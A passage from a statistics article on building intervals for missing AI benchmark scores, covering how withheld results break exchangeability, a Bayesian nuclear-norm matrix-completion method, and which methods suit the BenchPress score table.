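The argument requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the hidden scores and the new score is equally probable. Deliberate withholding violates this. Suppose prediction errors are normal with a standard deviation of 5 points, and developers withhold every result more than 5 points below the prediction. An interval calibrated on the published scores extends 6.9 points on either side of the prediction. It contains only 47% of withheld scores, but a test on hidden published scores would not reveal this, because the interval contains 90% of those.

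As with held-out tests, reweighting past errors can correct for unpopular models and benchmarks but not for this kind of withholding. In the example, no published score falls more than 5 points below its prediction, so there are no large shortfalls to give more weight to.

### Intervals from a prior

The ordinary nuclear-norm estimator has a Bayesian counterpart. Tolbert (2026), in *Nuclear Norm-Regularized Bayesian Matrix Completion*, uses a prior proportional to

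$$\exp\left(-\alpha\|L\|_*-\beta\|L\|_F^2\right),$$

which gives matrices with large singular values a low probability. With normal noise of known variance $\sigma^2$, the most probable matrix given the scores minimises the usual misfit plus $\alpha\sigma^2\|L\|_*+\beta\sigma^2\|L\|_F^2$. This is nuclear-norm penalisation with a small extra penalty. The full posterior, the distribution of $L$ given the scores, also provides a credible interval for every cell.

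When the noise variance is unknown, the posterior may have several peaks, which makes it harder to sample. Tolbert replaces the range of possible variances with a grid. For each value on the grid, the distribution of $L$ has a single peak, and a random walk can sample it reliably. The algorithm uses the average misfit of these samples to estimate the probability of each variance, then draws a variance and, given that variance, a matrix $L$.

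The theorem bounds the distance between the algorithm's output and the exact posterior. Because it concerns only the computation, it holds for any observation pattern, without assuming incoherence or random sampling. If the distance is 0.01, a set with a posterior probability of 90% contains between 89% and 91% of the draws. The theorem does not show that the posterior is centred near the true scores or that a 90% credible interval contains them 90% of the time.

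The difference is clear when older models have been scored only on older benchmarks and newer models only on newer ones. If the offsets are known, reversing the signs of the older models' rows and then of the older benchmarks' columns leaves every observed entry and the prior probability unchanged, but it changes the sign of every entry that pairs an older model with a newer benchmark, or the reverse. The posterior for such an entry is therefore symmetric around zero, whatever its true value. The algorithm can sample this posterior accurately, but whether the model is above or below its offsets cannot be determined from the scores.

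The likelihood also doesn't account for the decision to publish a score, so withheld scores bias the posterior as they bias other estimates. The number of steps grows only polynomially with the size of the table, but Tolbert does not intend the algorithm for practical use at current problem sizes.

### Using these methods on reported scores

A table like BenchPress's lacks something that each method needs.

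| Method | Interval is for | What the table lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues (abilities) | An ability, gap or chance of winning | Independent votes |
| Li and colleagues (ranks) | A rank | Independent votes with known probabilities |
| Karuturi and colleagues | A score on a new task | Known loadings |
| Fisch and colleagues | A model's average, or a gap between averages | A random choice of what to run |
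| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | A reported score | Known scores that resemble the missing ones |
| Tolbert | The true value in a cell | Equal noise in every cell, and evidence that the prior fits |

Turning scores into votes would not help, because the votes would not be independent. A benchmark with 20 scores gives 190 comparisons between models, but they come from only 20 measurements, so intervals that treat them as independent votes would be too narrow. The first paper on votes also extends its theory to tables whose entries are observed directly, as benchmark scores are. However, the theory requires all observation probabilities to be of the same order, which fails when a developer withdrew a model before a benchmark came out.

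The certificates of Karuturi and colleagues are easier to adapt because they use ordinary scores. However, a typical BenchPress benchmark has about 20 scores for estimating its loadings, so an interval that treats the estimated loadings as exact will be too narrow.

BenchPress's own intervals are the easiest to use because they were designed for incomplete tables of benchmark scores. They are most credible for a score that is missing for the same reasons as the hidden test scores, for example because nobody has yet run a popular benchmark on a new model.

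An evaluator who can run new tests can meet Fisch and colleagues' requirement for random selection by treating whole benchmarks as the columns and choosing at random which to run. Suppose the evaluator wants a model's average over a fixed list of 100 benchmarks, its scores have a standard deviation of 20 points across them, and the evaluator runs 25. The raw average of those 25 scores has a 95% interval of about plus or minus 6.8 points. If predictions from the public table have a correlation of 0.9 with the actual scores, using them to adjust the average narrows the interval to about plus or minus 3.0 points. Selective reporting by other developers may make these predictions worse, which widens the interval, but it does not bias the average because the evaluator chose the 25 benchmarks at random. With only 25 scores, the large-sample formulas are approximate, and the method gives no interval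 for any individual benchmark among the 75 left out.
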